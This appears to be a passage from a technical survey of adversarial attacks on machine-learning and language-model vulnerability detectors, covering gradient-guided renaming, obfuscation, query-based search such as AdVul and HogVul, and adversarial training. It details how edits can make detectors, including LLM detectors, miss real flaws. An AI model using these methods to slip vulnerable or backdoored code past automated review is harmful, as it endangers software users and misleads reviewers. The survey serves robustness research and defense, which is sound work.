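Even a carefully designed comparison can fail because there are too few functions in each class. Suppose an attack makes a detector miss 10 of 20 functions with a certain flaw. The observed rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 30% to 70%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of test cases grows:

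| Test cases | Misses | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 500 | 250 | 46% to 54% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 48% to 52% |

Many classes in real datasets are closer to the top row than the bottom. BigVul has roughly 12,000 vulnerable functions across 91 CWE types, or about 130 per type on average. A test set with a tenth of these would have about 13 per type, and fewer for rare types. The detector will misclassify some of them before any attack, which leaves even fewer for measuring the attack success rate. *Data and Context Matter* introduces a newer dataset, VulGate, which covers 180 types, but covering more types does not by itself provide more examples of each.

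Draper VDISC is better suited to such comparisons because of its size. A tenth of it is about 127,000 functions, of which roughly 8,300 are vulnerable. If functions are divided among the classes in the same proportions as findings, about 170 of the vulnerable functions have CWE-469. An observed rate of 50% would have an interval of about 42% to 58%. For the buffer overflows, with more than 3,000 test cases, the interval would extend less than two percentage points to either side.

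Comparing two small classes is even less certain, because both rates have sampling error. If an attack succeeds on 10 of 20 functions in one class (50%) and 15 of 20 in another (75%), Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.19. A difference at least this large would appear in almost one in five such comparisons if the two classes were equally easy to attack.

Picking out the most and least vulnerable classes after seeing the results makes false differences more likely. If 20 classes each had 20 test cases and a true attack success rate of 50%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 70% and the lowest about 30% by chance alone. BigVul's 91 types form 4,095 pairs, so testing them all at the usual 5% level could produce around 200 false differences even if every type were equally vulnerable. Choosing a few comparisons in advance avoids most of this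 problem, and a correction for multiple tests, such as Holm's method, reduces the remaining risk.

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent. Russell and colleagues removed about 90% of the functions in the Juliet suite as duplicates or near-copies, so 200 Juliet test cases might come from only 20 templates. If the attack succeeds or fails on all cases from a template together, the interval should be about as wide as for 20 cases. Removing near-copies before the test, or resampling whole groups of related functions when calculating the interval, gives a more realistic estimate.

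## Can a perturbed embedding be turned back into working code?

A perturbed embedding usually cannot be turned back into working code. FGSM and BIM perturb each embedding within a region that is normally too small to contain any other token's embedding, so the result does not correspond to a different program. Attackers who need source code therefore use the gradient to choose among real replacement tokens.

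### What counts as working code

An altered version of a vulnerable function has to meet four requirements:

- It consists of real tokens, and the detector's tokeniser produces the same tokens when it reads the finished text. If an attack puts the pieces `buf` and `fer` side by side, the tokeniser may read them as the single piece `buffer`, which has a different embedding.
- It compiles. A new name can't be a keyword, contain a bracket or clash with another name in the same scope.
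- It behaves as before. Suppose a function reads a global variable called `limit`, and someone renames a local variable to `limit`. The function may still compile but use the wrong variable.
- It keeps the flaw. A length check before the `strcpy` in `greet` would change nothing for names that fit in the buffer, but it would remove the overflow. "Not vulnerable" would then be the correct answer.

A program can check the first two requirements, but it cannot decide in general whether two pieces of code behave the same way. Attackers therefore mostly use edits that preserve behavior by design. Yefet and colleagues chose renaming local variables and adding unused ones because neither requires analyzing what the code does. They also point out that every change to code is visible, so they allow only one renamed or added variable per program.

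### Rounding to the nearest token

The most direct way to turn perturbed embeddings back into text is to replace each one with the vocabulary token whose embedding is nearest. *TextBugger* (2018) uses FGSM with this kind of replacement as a baseline for attacks on English text, and *Elephant in the Room* (2020) evaluates several related methods.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, a variable's current name has the embedding (0.2, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −1.0). FGSM adds ε to the first number and subtracts it from the second. There are three possible new names:

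| | Current name | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, −0.4) | (0.9, 0.8) |
| Distance from (0.3, 0.0), where ε = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Distance from (0.6, −0.3), where ε = 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.14 |

With ε = 0.1, the current name is still the nearest, so rounding undoes the attack. With ε = 0.4, rounding changes the name to b. The switch happens at ε = 0.325, where the perturbation is about twice as long as the original embedding.

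Rounding can replace the old token with a new one only if δ·d > ‖d‖²/2, where δ is the perturbation and d is the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. If the embeddings have 768 dimensions and are 2.83 apart, a perturbation aimed straight at the new token has to cover half that distance, which requires an ε of at least 0.05. FGSM chooses δ to increase the loss rather than to reach a particular token, so δ may point in a very different direction from d. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, ε has to exceed 0.5. BIM does not help if it rounds after every step, because rounding then undoes each small step.

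An ε large enough to change one name may also change keywords and brackets, because FGSM moves every token by about the same distance. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises rounding for replacing all the words in a text and producing "word-salad". Code altered in this way would rarely compile. Even if the attack perturbs only one variable, its occurrences can round to different names unless they all get the same perturbation.

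Rounding may also produce a useless name, because the result depends on distance and on the signs of the gradient. For example, if another variable is already named b, the embedding rounds to a once ε exceeds 0.5, even though, based on the gradient, switching to a would not be expected to raise the loss.

### Scoring real replacements

An attacker can avoid rounding by estimating the effect of each real replacement directly:

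score = (e_new − e_old)·g,

where e_new and e_old are the two embeddings and g is the gradient at the old one. In the example, the scores are:

- a: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 0.00
- b: −0.1 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−1.0) = 0.45
- c: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (−1.0) = −0.35

The attacker chooses b in a single step, without setting ε. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every candidate, whereas trying 50,000 tokens one by one would take 50,000 forward passes.

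Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced this estimate in *HotFlip* for replacing characters in news articles. They compute it from one-hot vectors by subtracting the gradient's entry for the old character from its entry for the new one, which gives the same number. Their attack fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only errors the classifier made with at least 90% confidence. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the embedding form of the estimate to choose replacement words in text that another model might learn from.

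For a variable, g is the sum of the gradients at all its occurrences, as for a shared perturbation. With the embeddings and gradients given earlier for `buf` and `tmp`, the score for renaming `buf` to `tmp` is −0.033, so the estimated loss falls slightly. The score would be +0.003 at the declaration alone, but renaming the variable only there would break the program.

*Vulnerable Code Search* applies the same sum to each piece of a name that the tokeniser splits, so the method also works for models like CodeBERT. It considers only pieces that can form part of an identifier, renames every occurrence of a variable and gives each variable a different name. The pieces occupy different positions, so their first-order effects add up and the attacker can choose each piece separately.

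Validity requirements can rule out most candidate replacements. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced whole words in film reviews, they allowed only words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these restrictions, they could fool the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Code allows more freedom because a compiler accepts any unused name, whatever it means, though a human reviewer might notice an odd one.

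### Why the estimate fails for large jumps

The score uses the same straight-line approximation as FGSM but applies it to a much longer step. A more accurate formula includes curvature:

L(e_old + d) − L(e_old) ≈ g·d + ½dᵀHd,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The first term grows in proportion to the distance, and the second with its square. A jump of 2.83 is about ten times as long as an FGSM step with ε = 0.01 and 768 numbers per token. In the same direction, the curvature term would be about 100 times as large.

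Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way from the current name to b changes the loss by 0.45t − 0.5t². A tenth of the way there, the loss has risen by 0.040, close to the gradient-based estimate of 0.045. At b itself, the loss has fallen by 0.05, although the estimate was a rise of 0.45. BIM's short steps limit this error, but a program cannot contain a name that is a tenth of the way from one token to another.

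Repeated names add another source of error. Renaming a variable that occurs ten times changes ten vectors at once. The estimate adds up their separate effects, but a transformer combines information from different positions, so the true change can include interactions between any of the 45 pairs of occurrences.

Srikant and colleagues found that the loss was not smooth when they attacked a model that predicts function names. They averaged the loss over small random shifts of the relaxed one-hot vectors, so that irregularities at a single point affected the gradient less. With the better of their two search methods, this raised the attack success rate from 23% to 30% when the attack could change one place in a program, and from 44% to 52% when it could change five. The improvement suggests that the gradient at a single point is often misleading, but it does not measure the gradient's error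 for individual replacements.

One response is to favour nearby tokens by dividing the score by the distance between the two embeddings, as Yang and colleagues describe. This gives 0.88 for b and −0.35 for c. It reduces the preference for long jumps, where the estimate is least reliable, but it can also miss a distant name that would work better.

A safer method uses the score only to make a shortlist. The attacker runs the model on, say, the 100 best candidates and keeps the one that raises the loss most. If one change is not enough, the attacker computes a new gradient and repeats the search. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept up to ten partly altered texts at each stage, which worked better than keeping only the best one.

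### DAMP

Yefet and colleagues combined gradient scoring with this kind of search in DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs). DAMP represents a local variable's name as a one-hot vector v and computes

v′ = v + η·∇vL(θ, x, y),

where η is the step size. For a targeted attack, it subtracts the gradient for the desired wrong label instead. The result is no longer one-hot, so DAMP takes the name with the largest entry, renames the variable throughout the program and runs the model again. If the prediction has not changed as desired, it repeats the process from the new name.

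A small η would cause the same problem as rounding. The current name's entry starts at 1 and every other name's at 0, so the current name would keep the largest entry. In the two-dimensional example, b overtakes it only if η exceeds about 2.2. Ranking names by the gradient alone avoids this, and Yefet and colleagues also describe the method that way.

They tested DAMP on two tasks, neither of which is vulnerability detection. In the first, a model called code2vec predicts the name of a Java method from its body. In the second, known as variable misuse, two graph networks (GGNN and GNN-FiLM) choose which variable belongs in a blank in C# code. The attack there renames an unrelated variable. All results are for programs that the model originally got right:

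| Model | Change | Untargeted success, DAMP | Untargeted success, random names | Targeted success, DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | rename a variable | 94.0% | 65.9% | 17.2% to 89.6% |
| code2vec | add an unused variable | 78.2% | 45.1% | 1.7% to 77.4% |
| GGNN | rename a variable | 42.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| GNN-FiLM | rename a variable | 16.5% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

The paper's headline success rates, up to 94% for untargeted attacks and up to 89% for targeted ones, both come from renaming variables to attack code2vec. The targeted figure is the highest among ten target labels, which average about 39%. For that label, a method that uses only word counts from the training data succeeded 91% of the time.

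Code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, so many small changes can produce a different prediction. The graph networks choose among two to five variables. A detector that outputs only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" is closer to the graph networks, so the 94% is probably a poor guide to how often DAMP would fool one.

### How much does the gradient contribute?

Random renaming alone fooled code2vec in two thirds of cases, but Srikant and colleagues found that random edits had no effect on the model they tested. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) compared random and gradient-guided choices for eight types of edit. Each edit leaves a single gap in the program, such as a variable name or the text in a print statement, and the attack fills it with one token. On code2seq, which also predicts method names, gradient-guided renaming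 of a local variable lowered the F1 score by 2.5 points from 41.4, while random renaming did not lower it. Adding a print statement lowered the score by 10.2 points with gradient-guided text and by 3.8 points with random text.

In these experiments, the gradient determined only the choice of token. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had to try the types of edit one by one because they could not use the gradient of the loss to compare them. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) likewise reports that gradients can guide the replacement of a single value, but not larger changes such as adding or removing statements.

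STRATA, the attack by Springer and colleagues, uses no gradients. It picks a token with a long embedding, repeats it five times and uses the result as a variable's new name. Code2seq represents a name by adding the embeddings of its first five pieces, so the repetition makes the vector five times as long. If the attacker cannot see the embeddings, choosing tokens that are frequent in the training data works almost as well:

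| Renaming attack on code2seq | F1 score as a share of its original value |
|---|---|
| Gradient-guided (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 93.9% |
| STRATA, tokens with long embeddings | 74.4% |
| STRATA, frequent tokens | 77.2% |

STRATA is also much faster. It prepared 20,000 examples within seconds, whereas the gradient-based method took several hours on the same machine.

However, STRATA used five tokens in this comparison, while the gradient-based attack used only one. With a single token chosen for its long embedding vector, STRATA lowered F1 from 0.369 to 0.362. That is a drop of about 2%, compared with 6% for gradient-guided renaming. The 2% excludes methods with no local variables to rename, which should make STRATA look stronger. STRATA's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from longer names. A gradient-guided attack with five tokens would be a fairer comparison.

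### Gradient-guided edits against language-model detectors

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested gradient-guided edits on vulnerability detection itself. They asked six large language models to classify 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, then applied five kinds of edit intended to leave each program's behaviour and flaw unchanged. They prepared the edits with the gradients of a separate open model, which makes this a transfer attack:

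| Detector | Flaws found before the edits | Share of those found despite every edit | Flaws found despite every edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 56.0% | 41.2% |

The last two columns are for an attacker who can try all five edits on each function and keep any that works. A single kind of edit was usually less effective. Success varied only modestly between vulnerability classes and was only weakly related to function length.

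How much the gradient helped depended on the edit. For one kind of edit, gradient-guided text succeeded in 91.5% of cases, compared with 13.2% for random text of the same length. Renaming with another model's gradients succeeded in 1% to 35% of cases, depending on the detector, which is not clearly better than the 7% to 30% for random names. Using the detector's own gradients raised the success rate of renaming from 5% to 85% on CodeAstra and from 27% to 93% on Qwen2.5-Coder.

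Sun and colleagues checked validity more carefully than most such studies. Of the 1,434 functions they tested, 90.9% still compiled after renaming, and all 1,434 compiled after each of the other edits. They do not claim to have verified that behaviour stayed the same, because most datasets of single functions lack the surrounding program needed to run the code.

Some of the detectors were already unreliable. CodeAstra flagged 70% of safe functions as vulnerable and GPT-5-mini flagged 54%, so part of their success at finding flaws came from flagging so much code. The newest of the six models dates from August 2025, so the results may not hold for more recent ones.

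## How do these losses compare with those from real changes to the code?

Real changes to code can leave a detector doing little better than guessing. None of the studies below ran FGSM or BIM on the detectors it tested, so their results don't allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of loss. They still show how much an attacker can achieve when the altered program must behave as before and keep its flaw.

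### The same changes for every program

In the simplest experiments, researchers choose the changes in advance, without looking at the detector. For *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust* (2021), Li, Tang and colleagues collected 6,803 C programs and trained four detectors on 80% of them. They rewrote the rest with Tigress, a tool that transforms C code while preserving its behaviour. They used eight kinds of change, such as splitting a function in two. Experts then spent about 105 hours checking that the flaws in 200 of the programs had survived.

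The headline result concerns SySeVR, an extended version of VulDeePecker that reads slices of related statements. Its false-negative rate rose from 9.9% to 68.1% and its false-positive rate from 7.0% to 19.9%. Both of the higher figures include the unaltered test programs. On altered programs alone, SySeVR missed 74.8% of the flaws on average and raised false alarms on 21.8% of the safe code. The other three detectors read whole functions:

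| Detector | Flaws flagged, original code | Safe code flagged, original code | Flaws flagged, altered code | Safe code flagged, altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR (slices) | 90.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% | 21.8% |
| Convolutional network | 81.2% | 10.5% | 44.1% | 46.0% |
| LSTM on tokens | 88.0% | 7.3% | 47.1% | 43.3% |
| LSTM on syntax trees | 87.6% | 7.3% | 47.7% | 42.0% |

A detector that guessed without using the code would flag vulnerable and safe code equally often. For every detector, the two rates differ by at least 70 percentage points on the original programs but by less than 6 on the altered ones, where the convolutional network flags safe functions slightly more often than vulnerable ones. Li and colleagues suggest that SySeVR misses more flaws because short slices are more sensitive to change. The table points to another explanation: all four detectors lost nearly all their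 ability to distinguish vulnerable code from safe code, and SySeVR tends to label code "not vulnerable" when it cannot distinguish the two.

Individual results differed from these averages. After the mildest change, the convolutional network still flagged 61% of vulnerable functions and 25% of safe ones. After function splitting, it flagged 42% of vulnerable functions and 58% of safe ones.

Unlike FGSM and BIM, Tigress does not use the correct label to choose its changes. It removes the patterns that the detector learned, so performance mostly ends up close to chance. It changes a lot of text. In the paper's example of function splitting, it also replaced a `for` loop with a `while` loop, arrays with pointers and named constants with numbers. The detectors had trained only on code in its original style, so part of the loss probably comes from the unfamiliar style rather than a weakness specific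 to attacks.

Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga, in *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors*, also applied a fixed set of changes, including renaming, splitting strings and adding code that does nothing. They tested two detectors of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in another user's browser. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 59.6% for VUDENC, an LSTM-based detector, and from 98.8% to 40.4% for a later model by two of the three researchers.

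These figures overstate the loss. The 42 altered samples were all vulnerable, so accuracy on them equals recall, whereas the original accuracy was also measured on safe code. Recall fell from 80.8% to 59.6% for VUDENC, a loss of 21 percentage points instead of 38. For the other model, it fell from 91.3% to 40.3%, a loss of 51 points instead of 58.

Even the comparison of recall is imperfect, because the researchers selected the 42 samples for containing typical signs of cross-site scripting, while the original recall comes from each model's earlier evaluation. The sample is also small. VUDENC detected 25 of the 42 flaws (95% interval about 45% to 73%), and the other model detected 17 (about 27% to 55%). Each interval lies below that model's original recall, so a real loss is likely, but its size is uncertain.

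### Changes chosen by search

An attacker who can query the detector can try many edits and keep the ones that work. *AdVul*, by Katoh, Pei and Xie, tested such an attack on three detectors. The attacker sees only the verdict and its confidence score. They look for the lines that most affect the score, then try changes to spacing, unused code, equivalent expressions and extra parentheses, keeping the best edit in each round. For each detector, the researchers attacked 100 vulnerable and 100 safe samples that it had classified correctly.

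| Detector | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Flaws hidden, of 100 | Safe samples flagged, of 100 | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | BigVul | 99.1% | 8 | 76 | 42.0% |
| VulDeePecker | resource-management errors (CWE-399) | 90.8% | 57 | 32 | 44.5% |
| GNN-ReGVD, a graph network | CodeXGLUE | 59.2% | 41 | 94 | 67.5% |

LineVul and VulDeePecker fail at similar overall rates but in opposite ways. The attack rarely hides a flaw from LineVul but can easily make it flag safe code as vulnerable. Someone trying to get a backdoor past a detector would succeed about seven times as often against VulDeePecker as against LineVul.

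The successful attacks needed fewer than two edits on average. In one example, three edits lowered LineVul's probability for a vulnerable function from 0.9999 to 0.34. Searching for important lines helped little. Choosing lines at random worked just as well against VulDeePecker, and the 67.5% for GNN-ReGVD comes from random selection, compared with 66.0% for the paper's own method.

Katoh and colleagues also measured accuracy after applying one kind of change wherever possible, without any search. Removing every tab lowered LineVul's accuracy from 99.1% to 8.7%. About 94% of the functions in its dataset are safe, so the detector must have wrongly flagged more than nine in ten of the safe ones. An attacker could use this to flood reviewers with false alarms but would hide few flaws.

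The GNN-ReGVD results show that stable accuracy can be misleading. Applying every possible edit of one kind never lowered the model's accuracy by more than about one point, yet the search changed two thirds of its correct verdicts. The blind edits may well have changed many verdicts too. Clean accuracy was 59%, so wrong verdicts that became correct could have offset correct ones that became wrong.

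*HogVul* combines renaming with changes to a program's structure and lets the results of each guide the other. The paper compares it with two older attacks, ALERT, which only renames variables, and DIP, which only inserts unused code. Against detectors based on CodeBERT, the success rates were:

| Dataset | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 78.4% | 59.8% | 89.7% |
| DiverseVul | 44.9% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
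| BigVul | 56.0% | 67.7% | 75.3% |

HogVul had the highest success rate on all three datasets, and also against GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. Renaming succeeded more often than adding unused code on Devign but not on the other two datasets, so neither kind of change is consistently more damaging. A further comparison on Devign included newer attacks, one of which, SLODA, succeeded against CodeBERT 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for HogVul.

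### Large language models as detectors

General-purpose language models do not need training on a vulnerability dataset, so they might depend less on its quirks. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared six of these models with UniXcoder, a smaller transformer trained on BigVul, by making six kinds of change to C and C++ functions from BigVul. Misleading function names and sanitising calls that did not remove the flaw worked against all seven models, but misleading variable names generally failed.

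UniXcoder had an F1 score of about 0.85 on clean code, against 0.61 to 0.66 for the language models. It had the advantage of training on the same dataset. The average relative change in accuracy under attack was:

| Model | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder | −6.1% |
| o3 | −13.2% |
| Qwen3 | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −14.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.1% |

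Wu and colleagues found little link between clean performance and robustness. Of the six language models, Gemini had the best clean F1 score and the largest loss. UniXcoder had the best clean score of all seven models and a small loss. Seven models are too few to rule out a link, but the results are a good reason not to infer robustness from clean accuracy.

GPT-4o's first place is less certain than it looks because gains offset losses in the average. Its accuracy on C++ rose by 6.7% across four of the changes, which the paper attributes largely to low clean accuracy in one of the tests. All six language models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

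Gains were common in a larger experiment. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on vulnerable files in four languages. GPT-4o rewrote each file using various kinds of obfuscation, which are changes that make code harder to understand without altering what it does. A model succeeded only if it named the right type of flaw, but it could also name others.

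A case here is one model's answer on one file with one kind of obfuscation. The study reports worsened and improved cases as shares of all cases. Dividing them by the average detection rates before obfuscation gives the last two columns:

| Language | Flaws detected before | Cases that worsened | Cases that improved | Detected flaws lost | Missed flaws gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% | 19% |
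| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% | 8% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% | 8% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% | 8% |

As a share of the flaws the models had detected before obfuscation, the loss was smallest in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, and largest in C. The paper concludes that Solidity is the most sensitive to obfuscation, which is true when the loss is measured as a share of all cases. But the models detected far more flaws in Solidity to begin with, so more detections could be lost.

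The net loss is below three percentage points in every language because improvements offset most of the damage. The obfuscation study by Li and colleagues suggests that some changes remove misleading surface cues and direct the model to the flaw. The models may also simply have reported more flaws, which could raise their scores without any better analysis of the code because every file contained a flaw. When the researchers counted any reported flaw as a success, the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on C code rose from 39% to 80% after the variables lost their meaningful names. Including safe files in the test would have shown how many of the extra reports were false alarms.

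Some kinds of obfuscation were far more effective than others. Virtualisation, which replaces ordinary code with instructions for a custom interpreter, had a success rate of about 80% on C and C++. Mixing programming languages reached about 75%. Both also affected two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, which otherwise lost few detections on the files where the 15 models had lost most. This choice of files probably makes the agents look more robust than they are, because files picked for one group's extreme results usually give less extreme results for another group.

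### Results by vulnerability class

These studies don't establish which vulnerability classes have the largest drop in detection. Two of the results each cover only one class. VulDeePecker missed 57 of 100 resource-management errors after the search, and the Python detectors' recall for cross-site scripting fell by 21 and 51 percentage points. We can't tell from these figures whether either flaw is easier to hide, because the detectors, languages and attacks all differ.

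The obfuscation study does compare vulnerability classes. Out-of-bounds reads and writes (CWE-125 and CWE-787), use of freed memory (CWE-416) and null pointer dereferences (CWE-476) had among the most worsened cases. They also had among the most improved cases, as did access-control errors and unchecked low-level calls. Li and colleagues argue that these flaws depend on context and on small details, such as a bounds check, so rewriting the code can hide or expose them.

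This is plausible, but the ranking counts cases without dividing by the number of files in each class, so a class with more files has more chances to appear in both lists. The researchers limited each class to five files per language in C, C++ and Python, which reduces the problem there, but they set no such limit for Solidity. A success rate for each class would be more informative than a count.

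Wu and colleagues report recall by class, but only for unaltered code. In C, the six language models found 91% of resource-management errors and 79% of pointer errors on average, while differences in C++ and Java were not statistically significant. The result for C is also uncertain, because its test statistics imply that the six models' results on 270 functions were treated as about 1,620 separate observations. Those observations are not independent if the models tend to miss the same functions. In the extreme case where all six always gave the same answer, the p-value would rise from 0.0006 to about 0.5.

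The other studies report even less about classes of flaw. Li and colleagues list the individual CVE entries that evaded each detector in their 2021 test, and *HogVul* gives only overall rates. Sun and colleagues found modest differences between classes, which is the best evidence so far that the effect of code-level attacks does not depend strongly on the type of flaw. However, they tested language models rather than the smaller detectors on which researchers would most naturally run FGSM.

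### Why success rates from different studies cannot be ranked

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the proportion of vulnerable functions in the sample. The attack on LineVul succeeded on 8% of vulnerable functions and 76% of safe ones, or 42% overall with equal numbers of each. If the sample had matched BigVul, where 5.7% of functions are vulnerable, it would have succeeded about 72% of the time.

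HogVul's 75% on BigVul may therefore not be much higher than AdVul's 42%, even though LineVul is a CodeBERT detector trained on that dataset. The attacks also differ, since HogVul can rename variables and AdVul does not. The two percentages don't show how much of the gap comes from the strength of the attack and how much from the mix of functions.

The number of queries matters too. *HogVul* compares the attacks on Devign under fixed limits on the total number of queries:

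| Total queries | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62.9% | 58.0% | 85.7% |
| 10,000 | 63.3% | 63.7% | 85.4% |
| 30,000 | 66.1% | 70.7% | 88.2% |

ALERT does better than DIP at the smallest limit, 5,000 queries, but worse at the largest, so a study's ranking of the two would depend on the limit it used. The difference at 5,000 queries could easily be chance, though, because ALERT attacked only 21 functions within that limit and DIP only 25.

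Reporting the best of several settings also raises the success rate. Katoh and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings on each detector, and their headline figures are the highest rates among them. At the weakest setting, with five edits' worth of lines to choose from, the rate for LineVul was 19.5%. Studies also differ in how they check that an altered program is still valid. If an edit accidentally removes the flaw, a study that still labels the program vulnerable counts the detector's correct verdict as a successful attack.

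Comparisons within a study avoid many of these problems if the attacks use the same detector, functions and query limit. Results from different studies aren't necessarily comparable, even if their datasets have the same name.

### Does an embedding-space figure bound the code-level loss?

Accuracy can be lower on real edits than under an embedding-space attack, because a small ε excludes most real edits. In the earlier example of a detector with 768 numbers per token and two names whose embeddings lie 2.83 apart, renaming one to the other moves the token ten times as far as FGSM does with ε = 0.01. But FGSM can choose the sign of each number's change separately, while a renaming can only move the token to another name's embedding.

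The first-order estimate shows how these two differences trade off. Let ‖g‖ be the Euclidean length of the loss gradient at one token. Suppose also that the gradient's entries resemble normally distributed noise and that the possible names lie in random directions:

| Change to one token | Distance moved | Cosine with the gradient | Estimated effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.80 | +0.22‖g‖ |
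| Random renaming | 2.83 | typically ±0.04 | typically ±0.10‖g‖ |
| Best of 50,000 names | 2.83 | about 0.15 | about +0.43‖g‖ |

A random renaming changes the loss less than FGSM does and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The best renaming raises the loss about twice as much as FGSM, despite being poorly aligned with the gradient. For a single token, FGSM is weaker than the best renaming when ε is below about 0.02 and stronger when ε is above it.

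Over a whole function, however, FGSM raises the estimated loss more than renaming a variable does, because it can change every token. With 300 tokens and equally large gradients, FGSM would raise the loss by about 66‖g‖, while renaming a variable that occurs ten times would raise it by at most about 4.3‖g‖. The estimate is least reliable for large changes to an embedding, such as a renaming, because a detector's loss could be flat around the current name and rise sharply near another. FGSM and BIM would then fail with a small ε, even though the renaming would succeed.

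A larger ε can restore the bound for renamings, but only if the permitted range includes every usable name, so ε must be at least the largest difference in any of the 768 numbers. For the two names above, that would typically be about 0.33. FGSM at this strength moves each token by about 9, more than four times the length of its embedding. Hardly any detector would be likely to withstand that, so accuracy would probably be close to zero, which is a valid lower limit on accuracy after renaming but too low to be useful.

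Even this limit holds only if the attack finds the worst point in the range, which FGSM and BIM may miss. It also covers only edits that replace tokens one for one. Adding a statement, splitting a function or removing tabs changes the number of tokens or their positions, so no value of ε on the original array covers these edits. Some of the largest losses above came from such changes.

The code-level figure doesn't bound the embedding-space loss either: renaming variables cannot affect the network of Russell and colleagues, but FGSM can.

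A fair comparison would run embedding attacks and real code edits on the same detector and the same correctly classified functions. The simplest version would restrict both to variable names, apply the same perturbation to every occurrence of a name, and increase ε up to and beyond the distance to the nearest usable replacement. The experimenter could then count the functions that the detector misclassifies only under perturbation, only under renaming, or under both. If the failures overlapped heavily, the faster embedding-space test could help choose which functions to examine with real edits. Otherwise, a developer would have to test for each weakness separately.

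## Does adversarial training reduce the loss of accuracy?

Adversarial training can make a vulnerability detector harder to fool, but most of the published evidence comes from attacks that edit code, not from FGSM or BIM. The benefit also varies widely between studies. One method cut attack success rates by about 11 percentage points in the paper that introduced it, but in a later retest it made detectors easier to attack in four of nine cases.

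### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst perturbation the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The maximum is the attacker's problem from before, which FGSM, BIM or a similar attack solves approximately, and the minimum is training. One pass over the data looks like this:

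```
for each batch of functions with correct labels y:
    E = embeddings of the functions
    δ = 0
    repeat K times:                      # weights stay fixed
        G = gradient of loss(f(E + δ), y) with respect to δ
        δ = δ + α · direction(G), pulled back within ε
    change the weights to lower loss(f(E + δ), y)     # δ stays fixed
```

Suppose the detector gives `greet` a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable, and the perturbation lowers that probability to 0.4. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.92. The label is still "vulnerable", so the training update changes the weights to reduce the loss of 0.92.

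If the direction is sign(G), the inner loop is FGSM or BIM, depending on the number of steps. Much work on text and code instead uses the fast gradient method (FGM), which divides the gradient by its length:

δ = ε·g / ‖g‖₂.

For a gradient of (0.3, −0.4) and ε = 0.1, FGM gives (0.06, −0.08), whereas FGSM gives (0.1, −0.1).

FGM implementations commonly add the weight gradient from the unaltered batch to the one from the perturbed batch, so the detector keeps learning from clean code. Some add the perturbation to the embedding matrix, which changes every occurrence of a token in the batch in the same way. They must restore the matrix before updating the weights, or the perturbation stays in the model.

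### Four methods and three kinds of result

SPACE, a method by Li, Wu and Zhao, gives all occurrences of an identifier the same perturbation. It averages the weight gradients from three inner steps. The first step uses no perturbation (δ = 0), so a third of each update comes from unaltered code. As written, the algorithm computes the third perturbation too late to affect the weights, so the detector never trains on a perturbation longer than 0.001 per identifier.

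EDAT, by Chen and colleagues, also perturbs identifiers, adding more initial noise to those that get more of the model's attention. *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, introduces MARVEL, which uses two copies of a model. One copy is trained on code with perturbed identifiers and the other on clean code. Each also learns partly from the other's predictions, and a final classifier combines the two.

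Li and colleagues introduced ZigZag in the study where they rewrote C programs with Tigress. ZigZag trains on rewritten programs instead of perturbed embeddings, so it uses a fixed list of code changes rather than searching for the worst δ.

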